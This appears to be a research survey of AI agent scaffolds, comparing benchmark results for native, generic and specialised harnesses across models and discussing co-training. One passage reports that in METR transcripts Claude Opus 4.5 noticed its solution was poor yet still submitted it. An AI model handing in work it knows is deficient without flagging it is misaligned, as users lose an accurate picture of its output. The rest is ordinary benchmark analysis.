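| Start afresh each time | 64.2 | 71.0 |

The last column makes the search strategies look less inferior. Starting afresh for each attempt produced a best submission about as good as the plain session's, but lost 6.8 points by choosing the wrong one to hand in, while the plain session lost only 1.9. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that independent attempts hold back different validation data, which makes their scores hard to compare. A single session can reuse the same data throughout. Much of the plain session's advantage over independent attempts therefore seems to come from choosing between solutions better, rather than finding better ones.

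The same problem affected agent teams. For these tests, the researchers used 14 competitions of medium difficulty that Kimi K3 could solve but Gemma 4 31B could not. The table gives medal rates with GLM 5.2 after 24 hours, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Setup | Submission chosen | Best submission made |
|---|---|---|
| Plain session | 55.7% (48.2–62.9) | 60.4% (53.2–66.8) |
| With encouragement to delegate to subagents | 45.2% (38.1–54.8) | 47.0% (38.1–56.0) |
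| Three sessions in parallel | 52.4% (42.8–61.9) | 60.7% (53.6–67.3) |
| Three in parallel, with messages between them | 33.3% (23.8–40.5) | 53.0% (45.8–60.1) |

In a task-by-task comparison, only parallel sessions with messaging had a significant drop, of 22.4 points (interval 10.8 to 33.7). These teams had made a medal-winning submission 53% of the time, so most of the loss again came from the choice of submission. For delegation, the interval ran from a loss of 22.0 points to a gain of 1.0.

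Session records suggest that an outer search program adds so little partly because the models can direct the search themselves. GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 typically built one general pipeline and spent the rest of the time patching it, reusing trained predictors and data-loading code. In a competition to identify individual whales from photographs, GLM 5.2 settled on a two-stage design within the first 17 of 80 recorded checkpoints. Over the other 63, it chose its own next steps as it swapped components, raised the image resolution and adjusted the threshold for declaring a whale new.

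The plain session still has a scaffold, which includes a register of submissions, tools for running jobs in the background and a tool that reports the time remaining. Removing the job tools alone made no significant difference, but removing the time tool as well cut the medal rate by 8.9 points (interval 1.7 to 15.9). This fits the distinction between teaching a method and supplying information, since the time tool supplies information the model can't easily work out. However, sending the model automatic messages about elapsed time at four points during the run lowered the medal rate by 10.6 points.

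### Published scaffolds and the exception at Gemma 4 31B

The ablation tested simple versions of search and delegation, so a carefully engineered system might still do better. Brilliantov and colleagues therefore ran four published scaffolds on 30 competitions, with the same models, hardware and 24-hour limit as the plain session. The scaffolds were MLEvolve, Arbor, AiScientist, in which one agent keeps its notes in files and can call subagents, and ScienceFlow, which runs exploratory workers in parallel. The table gives medal rates for the submissions each scaffold selected.

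| Model | Plain session | Arbor | AiScientist | MLEvolve | ScienceFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 52.2% | 50.0% | not run |
| GLM 5.2 | 62.5% | 45.8% | 47.1% | 39.2% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.4% | 50.0% | 45.6% | 26.7% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.8% | not run | 20.0% | 22.2% | not run |

With GLM 5.2, the plain session won medals in 62.5% of the competitions, against 47.1% for the best published scaffold, and all of its leads with this model were significant. With Gemma 4 31B, the weakest of the four models, MLEvolve beat the plain session by 10.5 percentile points (interval 6.4 to 14.7), although its lead in medals was not significant. Relative to the plain session, MLEvolve's scaffold gain is +10.5 points on Gemma and −15.4 on GLM 5.2, as we should expect of a substitute scaffold.

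However, the gains don't fall steadily as models get stronger. Kimi K3 reached the highest percentile of the four models in the plain session, yet with that model MLEvolve trailed the plain session by only 8.9 points and Arbor won as many medals. One possible reason is that the researchers ran most of their own experiments on GLM 5.2, which may have tilted the plain session's design towards GLM 5.2. They fixed faults in the other scaffolds and tested alternative settings for three of them, but acknowledge that uneven tuning remains a concern.

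In one of those tests, the result depended heavily on the model's reasoning effort. With DeepSeek V4 Flash at maximum effort, MLEvolve won no medals in ten competitions, but at medium effort it won medals 25% of the time. At medium effort the model wrote about a fifth as much reasoning per call, so the search completed 63 scripts per run instead of 19, and the share of faulty scripts hardly changed. The main comparison uses medium effort for this model and maximum effort for the others. Any scaffold that makes many separate calls will complete fewer of them if a newer model reasons for longer, although Brilliantov and colleagues consider the problem specific to DeepSeek V4 Flash.

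With GLM 5.2, the plain session's model calls also cost more, at an estimated $12.12 per run compared with $1.95 for AiScientist. The plain session resends its whole history to the model on every turn, while AiScientist starts shorter conversations and keeps its notes in files. The difference matters less here because renting the graphics processor for 24 hours costs between $24 and $85, but it could decide which scaffold is worth using for an agent that needs no such hardware.

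To check their results outside Kaggle, the researchers ran three of the scaffolds on 40 tasks from NatureBench, where an agent tries to beat the best published result from a recent scientific paper. With GLM 5.2, the plain session succeeded on 21.7% of tasks, AiScientist on 17.5% and MLEvolve on 10.8%. With Kimi K3, the plain session and AiScientist were nearly tied, at 26.7% and 27.1%. The benchmark counts only an agent's best submission, and MLEvolve submitted about half as many answers as the others, which may have lowered its score.

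Brilliantov and colleagues list other limitations. MLE-bench uses public competitions, so a model may have seen solutions in training, although a comparison of the agents' code with 1,350 real solutions showed no sign of copying. For their main comparison of scaffolds, they corrected four competitions that had missing data or leaked answers, but they used the uncorrected versions to compare search strategies. Limited resources allowed only three or four 24-hour runs per task, and they tested only a few simple ways of coordinating several agents.

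### How components combine

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested whether five common parts of a scaffold work well together: tools, a planning instruction, a memory of earlier observations, an instruction to reason in steps, and a prompt to reflect after each step. Liu ran all 32 combinations, from none to all five, on two benchmarks, HotpotQA and GSM8K. The main model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024.

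Tools accounted for most of the benefit. On HotpotQA, the small model averaged 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five parts over ten repetitions, on a 0-to-1 measure of word overlap with the correct answer. On GSM8K, it reached 43% accuracy with tools, step-by-step reasoning and reflection together, compared with 24% with all five parts and 22% with tools alone. The full scaffold therefore did worse than a smaller one on both benchmarks, but the best smaller scaffold differed between them.

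Liu also calculated each part's Shapley value, which is the average change in score from adding that part, across every possible order of adding the parts. On HotpotQA, tools had a value of +0.177 and planning had a value of −0.029, with an interval from −0.055 to −0.003. Planning also had a negative value on GSM8K. However, planning here was an instruction to break the task into sub-goals, so these results provide little evidence about an outer program that does the planning.

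Using the full set of components did less harm with stronger models. The best combination on HotpotQA beat the full set by 32% with Llama 3.1 8B, 19% with the 70B Llama and less than 1% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Some components had no value with the small model, so their value didn't simply decline as models improved. Adding reflection to tools lowered the 8B model's score from 0.284 to 0.212 in one run, raised the 70B model's from 0.369 to 0.441, and made practically no difference for Haiku. A component may help only once a model is fairly capable, and may stop helping when models become stronger still.

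That interpretation is tentative because only the smallest Llama had repeated runs and the models differ in much more than strength. Haiku still had room to improve, since its scores, all between 0.395 and 0.398, were below the 70B model's best.

### Coding agents in native and generic scaffolds

Developers now sell coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with scaffolds made for their own models. If strong models no longer needed these native scaffolds, they should do about as well in a generic one.

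In February 2026, METR compared models' time horizons under different scaffolds. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which the model succeeds half the time. To see how much the results depended on chance, METR recalculated each comparison on random samples drawn repeatedly from its data, called bootstrap samples. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon with Claude Code than with a simple loop based on ReAct in 50.7% of these samples. GPT-5 had a longer time horizon with Codex than with Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

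In the GPT-5 comparison, Triframe, which uses an advisor, actors and raters, beat Codex, the simpler loop, in about 85% of the samples. METR's preliminary measurements also suggest that GPT-5 does better in Triframe than in ReAct, while Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct. These results show no clear benefit from native scaffolds on these tasks, but they don't show that GPT-5 no longer needs an elaborate one.

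METR also checked whether the native scaffolds had run short of tokens, but raising the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the result. Judging by the transcripts, the problem seems to be that developers design these products for use with a person present. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help to a user who wasn't there. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code found at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor but still submitted it.

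The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports a very different result for Codex. On this harder programming benchmark, GPT-5 scored 25 points higher in Codex than in Terminus 2, a scaffold that offers only a terminal. For the later GPT-5.4, the difference was about 4 points, a carry-over of roughly 0.17. The comparison is close to what the definition of obsolescence requires because it covers two models from one developer on one benchmark with the same pair of scaffolds, though Codex itself may have changed between the two measurements. Weaker models also gained more within the GPT-5.4 generation, where Codex added 12.4 points for the smaller mini version and 14.7 for nano, the smallest.

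The financial software company Ramp published a broader comparison, which the blogger micjm (2026) analysed in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*. Ramp ran programming agents in their native scaffolds and in a generic one that offers only a shell. Switching to the generic scaffold lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 73.4% to 73.0% and that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna from 52.4% to 42.6%. Claude Opus 5.5 gained 3.4 points.

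To look for a trend, micjm plotted the change for 13 models against an index of general ability. More capable models tended to lose less, but the index explained only about 30% of the variation (R² = 0.304, p = 0.051). GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder had nearly the same index scores, 42 and 41, but Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost 0.8. The trend could partly reflect differences between developers, since the two Claude models near the top of the index both did well with just a shell and two OpenAI models had the largest losses. Each native scaffold is also a different program, so the comparison doesn't hold the scaffold fixed.

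Ramp's figures more strongly support a less striking conclusion, that native scaffolds still help most models. Opus 5.5 was the only one of the 13 models that scored higher in the generic scaffold. If the choice of scaffold made no difference and the models were independent, a split at least this lopsided would occur only about once in 300 tries. Some models share a scaffold, so they aren't fully independent, but the benefit is still hard to attribute to chance.

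Other evidence also suggests that scaffolds still matter. Scale AI's *SWE Atlas is Complete* reports that, on tasks that include writing tests and reorganising code, models explored and ran code 1.5 to 2 times as much in their native scaffolds as in a generic one, and scored noticeably higher. *How good is your harness?* separates the effects of models and scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and finds that picking the best scaffold gains about as much as picking the best model. Part of the best scaffold's lead will be luck, because it was picked from many, but probably not all of it. On GAIA and on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, some scaffolds help stronger models more than weaker ones.

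### What a non-significant difference can rule out

Many of these comparisons find no significant difference between two scaffolds, but their data may still be compatible with a useful difference. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) ran 80 private programming tasks with Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's own agent software and in a neutral scaffold. Anthropic's software scored 1.25 points lower, with an interval from −10.0 to +7.5. That interval includes a five-point improvement, so a developer who would welcome one can't tell from this result whether Anthropic's software offers it.

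Detecting small gains takes far more tasks than most benchmarks have. Suppose two scaffolds get different results on one task in five, and one is truly three points better. A researcher would need about 1,700 tasks, with one run each, to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the usual 5% threshold. MLE-bench has 75 tasks. Brilliantov and colleagues gain precision by repeating runs on each task, but their intervals cover only the variation between runs on a fixed set of competitions, not how much the result would change with different competitions.

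Several small gains can also add up to one that is large enough to detect. In the six-hour sessions with GLM 5.2, Brilliantov and colleagues separately tested minor additions, including the time tool, delegation and a tool for finding pretrained models. None significantly raised the medal rate on its own. Six of them together raised it from 36.8% to 41.8%, a gain of 5.0 points with an interval from 1.5 to 8.4. Removing each addition because its own result was not significant would have lost that gain.

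Such estimates are unstable. Delegation lowered the medal rate by 10.5 points in the 24-hour test but raised it by 4.0 points in a 12-hour test and 2.4 points in the six-hour sessions, and none of these effects was significant. The setups differed, so delegation may help in shorter runs, but all three numbers may also be mostly noise.

A non-significant result can still be informative if its interval excludes gains large enough to matter. The interval for UCB1 against starting afresh rules out an advantage of more than about 7 percentile points on those competitions. With GLM 5.2, MLEvolve clearly did worse than the plain session on that benchmark, scoring 12 to 19 percentile points lower. For Arbor with Kimi K3, the difference in medal rate was 0.0, with an interval of 5.6 points either way, so a real gain of a few points remains possible.

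An average over mixed tasks can hide large effects in both directions. In Arjmandi's comparison, the native scaffold scored 9.0 points lower on 61 repository tasks but 23.7 points higher on 19 programming-contest tasks, which produced an overall difference of only 1.25 points. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested on new data. Task selection can also hide effects. The test of agent teams used 14 competitions and excluded those that Kimi K3 had failed to solve, which may be where a team would help most.

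Scaffolds with similar scores can also differ greatly in cost. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For each model, success rates differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds, and only the largest difference was significant, but tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. A scaffold that no longer raises a strong model's score may still be worth keeping if it does the same work for much less money.

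## Scaffolds that help stronger models more

Some scaffolds are complements, meaning they help a strong model more than a weak one. They give the model a resource, such as a search tool, that a stronger model uses better. If complements are common, engineers can't assume that the next model will make their work unnecessary.

### Why a gain can rise and then fall

Even a scaffold that only corrects mistakes can look like a complement for a while. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. The model solves the task with probability p¹⁰. A checker that repairs half of all mistakes raises the success rate of each step to (1 + p)/2.

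| p | Score without checker | Score with checker | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5.6% | 5.5 |
| 0.80 | 10.7% | 34.9% | 24.1 |
| 0.95 | 59.9% | 77.6% | 17.8 |
| 0.99 | 90.4% | 95.1% | 4.7 |

A weak model makes so many mistakes that repairing half of them rarely saves the task, and a very strong model makes few mistakes to repair. A researcher who tested only the two weakest models would therefore conclude that the checker complements model ability, while one who tested only the two strongest would conclude that it substitutes for it. Measured in log-odds, the gain falls steadily as models get stronger, from 4.1 to 0.7.

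The gain from a tool that provides access to something new, however, keeps growing as the model improves. If the task is impossible without a search tool, the baseline score stays at zero, so the gain is the full p¹⁰.

### The GAIA experiment

The best-known evidence against shrinking gains is *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, in which the results went against Starace's registered prediction that stronger models would benefit less. He compared three scaffolds:

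- the ReAct loop
- Planner-Actor-Rater, in which one model call writes a short plan, another carries it out with tools, and a third accepts the answer or sends it back
- planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a full plan without tools and then follows it from a fresh prompt

Five models attempted 53 questions at Level 1, the easiest level, and 86 at Level 2, three times each. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model tested, had the largest gap between its best and worst scaffolds, 28 points at Level 2.

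That figure comes from what Starace calls the robust slice of the data, which leaves out 314 attempts affected by a software defect. The primary slice counts those attempts as failures and shows a gap of 14 points. All 314 were by Claude models in the two planning scaffolds. During the experiment, Anthropic's servers began returning an error code for failed page fetches that Anthropic's own software library did not recognise. This crashed the library and led to the attempt ending. A patch stopped the crashes, but the underlying error still ended some attempts.

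The table shows the Level 2 results. The last column compares the two planning scaffolds with each other.

| Model | ReAct score | Planner-Actor-Rater gain over ReAct, primary | Same gain, robust | Planner-Actor-Rater minus planner-then-executor, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | +11.2 | +19.3 | +26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | +9.7 | +22.1 | +3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | +14.0 | +27.9 | +1.3 |
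| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | +5.8 | +5.8 | −10.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | +1.6 | +1.6 | −4.3 |

The true gain for Opus probably lies between the figures for the two slices. The defect ended 43 of its 258 Planner-Actor-Rater attempts. Without the defect, the gain would be between 14.0 points, if Opus failed all 43, and 30.6 points, if it solved them all. The robust figure assumes that Opus would have done as well on these attempts as on the others. But the error arose when the software had trimmed old web addresses from a long history, so it probably affected longer and harder attempts more often.

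In a regression on the robust slice, Planner-Actor-Rater helped Opus significantly more than it helped Haiku, Gemini or GPT-5.5, but none of those differences is significant in the primary slice. In both slices, the two of the five models with the highest ReAct scores gained the least from Planner-Actor-Rater.

The ReAct agent also had a web browser, while the two planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so any gain over ReAct combines the effects of planning and of different tools. The last column avoids this problem because it compares the two planning scaffolds, which had the same tools. Among the Claude models, the difference between them shrinks from 26.2 points for Haiku to 1.3 for Opus, as Starace had predicted for the experiment as a whole. Gemini, however, still scored 10.9 points higher with planner-then-executor.

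Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off. His registered plan called for it to be on, but pilot runs showed that reasoning costs varied unpredictably. A separate planner and rater may supply some of the reasoning that the models would otherwise do themselves, so the planning scaffolds might add less in normal use, with reasoning on.

Level 1 followed the original prediction more closely. In the robust slice, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. Opus already scored above 80% in that slice with every scaffold, so it had little room to improve. In the ten-step calculation, too, a scaffold adds little on tasks a model nearly always solves and more on tasks it solves about half the time.

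### Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard

Stronger models appear to gain much more from a scaffold on CORE-Bench Hard. In this benchmark, the agent gets the code behind a published paper and must install it, run it and answer questions about the results. *The Harness Moves the Score* (Donahue, 2026) compares three Claude models in Claude Code and in CORE-Agent, which it calls a generic baseline, and concludes that newer models gain more from Claude Code. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *CORE-Agent* and *Claude Code* pages confirm the paper's figures but also list a fourth model, Opus 4.1.

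| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 28.9% | 46.7% | +17.8 | +0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 51.1% | 42.2% | −8.9 | −0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 37.8% | 62.2% | +24.4 | +1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 42.2% | 77.8% | +35.6 | +1.57 |

For the three models that Donahue includes, the growth remains when scores are converted to log-odds. Opus 4.1 is an exception because it was the best of the four models in CORE-Agent but did worse in Claude Code.

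The scores are also noisy because each comes from a single run on 45 tasks. The rise from 17.8 to 35.6 points amounts to eight tasks, and its standard error is about 14 points if the runs are independent. The results also depend on the reasoning setting. With high reasoning in CORE-Agent, Sonnet 4 scored 33.3% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 44.4%, so Claude Code's advantage shrinks to 13.3 and 17.8 points. Opus 4.5 scored the same at both settings.

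CORE-Agent isn't really generic, either. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a specialist scaffold with prompts written for reproducing papers. The leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold is a better generic baseline, and Opus 4.5 scored only 33.3% with it, according to the page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. Claude Code beats that baseline by 44.4 points with Opus 4.5, by 28.9 with Sonnet 4.5 and by 6.7 with Opus 4.1, even though Opus 4.1 scored lower in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent.

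*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, by the leaderboard's team, later reported that the automatic grader had wrongly rejected answers over tiny rounding differences and some valid readings of vague questions. The team marked Opus 4.5's answers to eight affected tasks as correct and dropped a ninth task that had become impossible because the original data was no longer online. These changes raised the score of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code to 95.5%. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard shows no such correction for any other run, so it would be unfair to compare 95.5% with CORE-Agent's 42.2%. But even if CORE-Agent got credit for all eight tasks, it would reach only about 61%, 34 points behind. Without corrected scores for the older models, nobody can tell whether the growth across models would remain after regrading.

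The team suggests that the jump with Opus 4.5 may have come from Anthropic tuning the 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or from CORE-Agent's detailed instructions starting to hold stronger models back. In the second case, Claude Code's gain grew because the baseline, CORE-Agent, had become obsolete.

CORE-Agent still beat the general-purpose scaffold by 4 to 16 points with the 4.5 models, which suggests that its instructions were still useful. But both scaffolds use the same software library, smolagents, so they could share a weakness that matters more for newer models. Extra spending doesn't explain Claude Code's result, because its Opus 4.5 run cost $87, compared with $169 for CORE-Agent's.

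### Fixed scaffolds on stronger models

Claude Code changes often, so runs months apart may not use the same scaffold. *StarHarness* (2026) avoids this problem by developing one scaffold with GPT-5.4 and running it unchanged on other models. On ITBench, a benchmark of IT operations, the scaffold added 46.3 points for GPT-5.4-mini, 35.0 for GPT-5.4 and 27.9 for GPT-5.5. The carry-over from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 is 0.80.

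On EnterpriseOps-Gym, a benchmark of business tasks, the gain from the scaffold rose from 17.5 points for GPT-5.4-mini to 20.4 for GPT-5.4. In log-odds, it fell slightly, from 1.05 to 0.94. The same scaffold can therefore help a stronger model more on one scale and slightly less on the other.

In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) tested a much smaller change to a scaffold, running OpenAI's Codex on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, whose rules the player has to discover. A short script starts the agent and prompts it again whenever it stops early. The baseline prompt tells the agent to keep working until it has finished. The "stop-and-report" prompt tells it to stop and report back whenever it is unsure how to proceed. No human reads the report. The script only reminds the agent of its goal, suggests rereading the instructions if necessary, and tells it to continue.

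Rodionov also tested a scaffold designed for these games. It files observations by level and attempt, restarts failed games automatically and requires the agent to keep a written description of how the game works. It contains no extra game rules or solutions. The scores below reflect both how many levels the agent completed and how few actions it needed compared with a reference player.

| Model and reasoning effort | Baseline | Stop-and-report | Specialised scaffold | Specialised lead over stop-and-report | Share of the remaining shortfall removed |
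|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% | 34.9% | 53.2% | 18 points | 28% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5% | 52.4% | 71.1% | 19 points | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8% | 77.3% | 92.2% | 15 points | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6% | 91.0% | 97.9% | 7 points | 76% |

Stop-and-report raised the average score in all four settings, by 1.4 to 7.3 points. Both models gained more at the lower effort setting, so the gain depended more on reasoning effort than on the model. Stop-and-report also raised costs by 2% to 52%, so part of the benefit may come from extra computation. That is less likely for GPT-5.6 Sol at extra high effort, which gained 6.5 points while its cost rose only 2%.

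The specialised scaffold's lead over the general agent fell from 18 points to 7, as we should expect of a substitute. But a general agent that scores 91% can gain at most 9 points. The last column shows the share of the gap to a perfect score that the specialised scaffold closed, which rose from 28% to 76%. By the first measure, the scaffold seems likely to become useless soon, but by the second it is becoming more valuable.

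Part of the specialised scaffold's lead came from enforcing a rule that every agent already had in its instructions, which was to restart a game after losing it. When Rodionov had the script restart lost games instead of leaving the decision to the model, the change recovered between 34% and 60% of that lead. Even GPT-5.6 Sol did better when the software enforced the rule than when the model had to remember and apply it.

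Practice comes closer to being a true complement in a second test, in which the agent navigated labyrinths. Seven practice labyrinths before the real one lowered GPT-5.5's score in all four comparisons, by 2.4 to 8.5 points, but raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by more than 2 points at extra high effort. At maximum effort, the effect on GPT-5.6 Sol was mixed. Practice seems to help only if the model can apply what it learned without getting distracted by it. On Terminal-Bench, the effect of stop-and-report ranged from −1.5 to +2.3 points, with no consistent direction.

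### Why some studies credit the model and others the scaffold

Two larger surveys seem to contradict each other on how much scaffolds matter overall. The blog post *The Scaffolding Myth* (2026) reports that in Exgentic, an IBM benchmark, the choice of model explains 28.2% of the variation in agents' performance and the choice of scaffold 0.6%. But Gundlach and colleagues find that scaffolds explain more of the variation in price-performance than models do.

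The studies sampled very different scaffolds. Exgentic compared five general-purpose scaffolds, including Claude Code and two versions of ReAct, without adapting them to particular tasks. Gundlach and colleagues mainly compared specialist scaffolds, each written for one benchmark, with a single general-purpose baseline, which may make the specialist scaffolds look better than they are. The model share also depends on which models are sampled, because adding one very weak model to either study would raise it.

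Averaging over models can hide large effects, just as averaging over tasks can. Suppose one model scores 60% with scaffold X and 40% with scaffold Y, while another scores 40% with X and 60% with Y. Each scaffold averages 50%, so the choice of scaffold explains none of the variation by itself, yet the better scaffold for each model raises its score by 20 points. This may partly explain the 0.6%, since Rodionov notes that Exgentic's researchers still found that the scaffold mattered for a given model.

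The treatment of cost widens the gap between the results. Gundlach and colleagues first predicted each score from its benchmark and the price of the run, then measured how much adding either the model or the scaffold improved the prediction. Suppose a $1 model scores 50% and a $10 model scores 70%. If that is the usual return on extra spending, price already accounts for the difference, and adding the model doesn't improve the prediction. But if two scaffolds both score 60% and one costs $1 while the other costs $100, they are equally accurate but differ greatly in price-performance. Gundlach and colleagues found price differences of up to about 100 times for the same accuracy.

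Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed the same leaderboard without adjusting for price and found no sign that either models or scaffolds caused more of the variation. They also used more model settings and a different statistical method, so price may not be the only reason their result differs. They found that scaffolds often change which tasks an agent solves without changing its overall score. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the agreement between model rankings under different scaffolds ranged from 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard.

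These percentages don't measure how quickly scaffolds become obsolete. A scaffold could explain half the variation among today's models and still add nothing to the next one. Gundlach and colleagues say their data covers too little time to show how scaffolds' effects change.

Donahue looked for a trend in 64 cases where one model ran in two different scaffolds. The gap between the two scores grew by 2.6 points for each year later that a model was released. But for the SWE-bench entries, he took the lowest and highest scores submitted for each model, and newer models have more submissions. More submissions tend to widen the range even if scaffolds matter no more than before.

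### Opposite results for Claude Code with the same model

On CORE-Bench Hard, Opus 4.5 scored 35.6 points higher with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent, but METR found no advantage for Claude Code over a ReAct loop with the same model. The most likely causes of the disagreement are the different baselines and tasks. CORE-Agent may have suited Opus 4.5 worse than a plain loop would. CORE-Bench Hard also requires a lot of software installation, which may suit Claude Code better than METR's tasks do.

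*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), which compares Claude Code with mini-SWE-agent, also supports the baseline explanation. Averaged over four models, the two differed by 0.2 points (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2). Any lead for Claude Code was small even with Claude Opus 5.5, the model its developer designed it for. Claude Code therefore seems to add a lot over an awkward baseline but very little over a good simple one.

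*ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office-work agents, compared each developer's own scaffold with OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with many models. With no added instructions, the developer's scaffold led by 10 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 17 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 29 for GPT-5.4. When the researchers gave both scaffolds the same skill files and general guidance, the leads fell to 5, 1 and 6 points. Without those instructions, Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, appeared to help the stronger model more, since it led by more with Opus than with Sonnet. But most of that advantage came from information that anyone could add to another scaffold.

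### Training a model inside its own scaffold

A developer that owns both the model and the scaffold can also fit them to each other. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could train Claude by reinforcement learning inside Claude Code, with the same tools and formats it will later use. Engineers could then adjust Claude Code to the new model's strengths and repeat the process. Gains from this co-training would grow with each generation, but only for matched pairs of model and scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues stress that they can't tell from their data whether this has happened.

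The evidence that scaffolds help stronger models more is mixed. The large CORE-Bench gains of the 4.5 models fit this idea, but the benefit did not grow steadily, since Sonnet 4 gained 17.8 points from Claude Code and the later Opus 4.1 lost 8.9. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models improve scaffolds, compared native scaffolds with shared ones in 20 pairings of model and task. The native scaffold did better in nine and the shared scaffold in eleven. On GAIA, two GPT models did much better in Codex, while Claude and Kimi models gained little or nothing from their own scaffolds.

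Such an advantage may also fade. Most of Codex's lead over a terminal-only scaffold disappeared between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. If more models are trained on many tool formats, as Qwen3-Coder-Next was, they should depend less on any one scaffold.

If co-training matters, outside developers will find it hard to keep their gains. The leaderboard's team warns in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that they may have to keep modifying their scaffolds to suit each new model, while the model's developer can fine-tune the model to suit its own scaffold. An outside scaffold could then become obsolete even if the new model hasn't learned to do anything the scaffold does.

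A crossed experiment would show whether matched pairs have a special advantage. Take models A and B from two developers and run each in both developers' scaffolds, H_A and H_B. Then calculate:

I = [S(A, H_A) − S(A, H_B)] − [S(B, H_A) − S(B, H_B)]

If H_A is simply the better scaffold, it helps both models equally and I is zero. But if A scores 70% in its own scaffold and 60% in B's, while B scores 66% in its own and 62% in A's, then I is 10 − (−4) = 14 points, the sum of each model's gain from using its own scaffold. Researchers would need to fix the budget and the scaffold versions, and make sure that neither scaffold handles the other developer's model through faulty translation software.

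A positive result still wouldn't prove that training was the cause, because engineers may have written the scaffold around the model's known habits. Outsiders could test for familiarity by renaming the tools and changing the request format without changing what the tools do. A model that had merely learned the original format should lose much of its advantage. The most direct test would be to train two copies of the same model with equal amounts of computation, one only in the developer's scaffold and the other in many scaffolds, and then run both in the developer's scaffold and in one that neither had seen.

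## How a scaffold's work moves into the model, and what cannot move

A developer that trains a model inside its own scaffold may later be able to delete parts of that scaffold, because training can give the model behaviours that the scaffold used to supply. This process, called absorption, happens in post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on large collections of text. First, the scaffold gets the current model to produce successful runs. The developer then trains a model to imitate those runs, or rewards them, which makes the behaviour in them more likely. The next model behaves the same way unprompted, so the part of the scaffold that enforced the behaviour adds little.

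### Training by imitation and by reward

Imitation is the simpler method. *AgentArk* (2026) uses it to train a single model on reasoning that several cooperating agents produced. Given a task x, a successful transcript with tokens r₁ to rₙ and the correct answer y, training lowers this quantity:

loss = −Σ ln p(rₜ | x, r₁ … rₜ₋₁) − ln p(y | x, r)

A term in the loss is large when the model gives a low probability to the next token in the transcript. Suppose one of the agents was a critic, and the transcript contains the word "Check" where the single model would have written it 5% of the time. That token adds 3.0 to the loss, but only 0.7 if training raises its probability to 50%. After training on enough transcripts like this one, the model starts checking its work without a critic.

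Reinforcement learning needs no transcript to copy. The model attempts each task several times, a program scores the results, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoScaffold*, explain why a scaffold can help here. Common methods compare each attempt with the others on the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task if all its attempts fail or all succeed. If each of G independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of a mixed result is:

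u(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, only about 8% of tasks will produce both successes and failures in eight attempts. A scaffold that raises the success rate to 30% increases that share to 94%.

Zhang and colleagues had a teacher model read a student model's attempts during training and add strategies and hints to the student's prompts. They removed these additions for the evaluation. In the household simulation ALFWorld, the students' success rate was 7.2 points higher than that of students trained with reinforcement learning alone. With a fixed set of published skills, students scored 8.1 points lower than with reinforcement learning alone. Guidance during training therefore seems to need regular revision as the student improves. If a hint is too strong, the student may succeed without learning to solve the task by itself.

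### Reasoning and coding sessions

Step-by-step reasoning is the best-known example of a technique that moved from prompts into the model. *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (McAteer, 2026) traces this change from 2022, when prompting was the only way to make a model reason, to OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, in late 2024. Reinforcement learning can produce this change even if the reward depends only on the final answer. A model is right more often when it writes out intermediate steps and corrects its mistakes, so training makes it do both more often. This would explain why Meincke and colleagues found that telling reasoning models to think step by step improved their results only slightly or made them worse.

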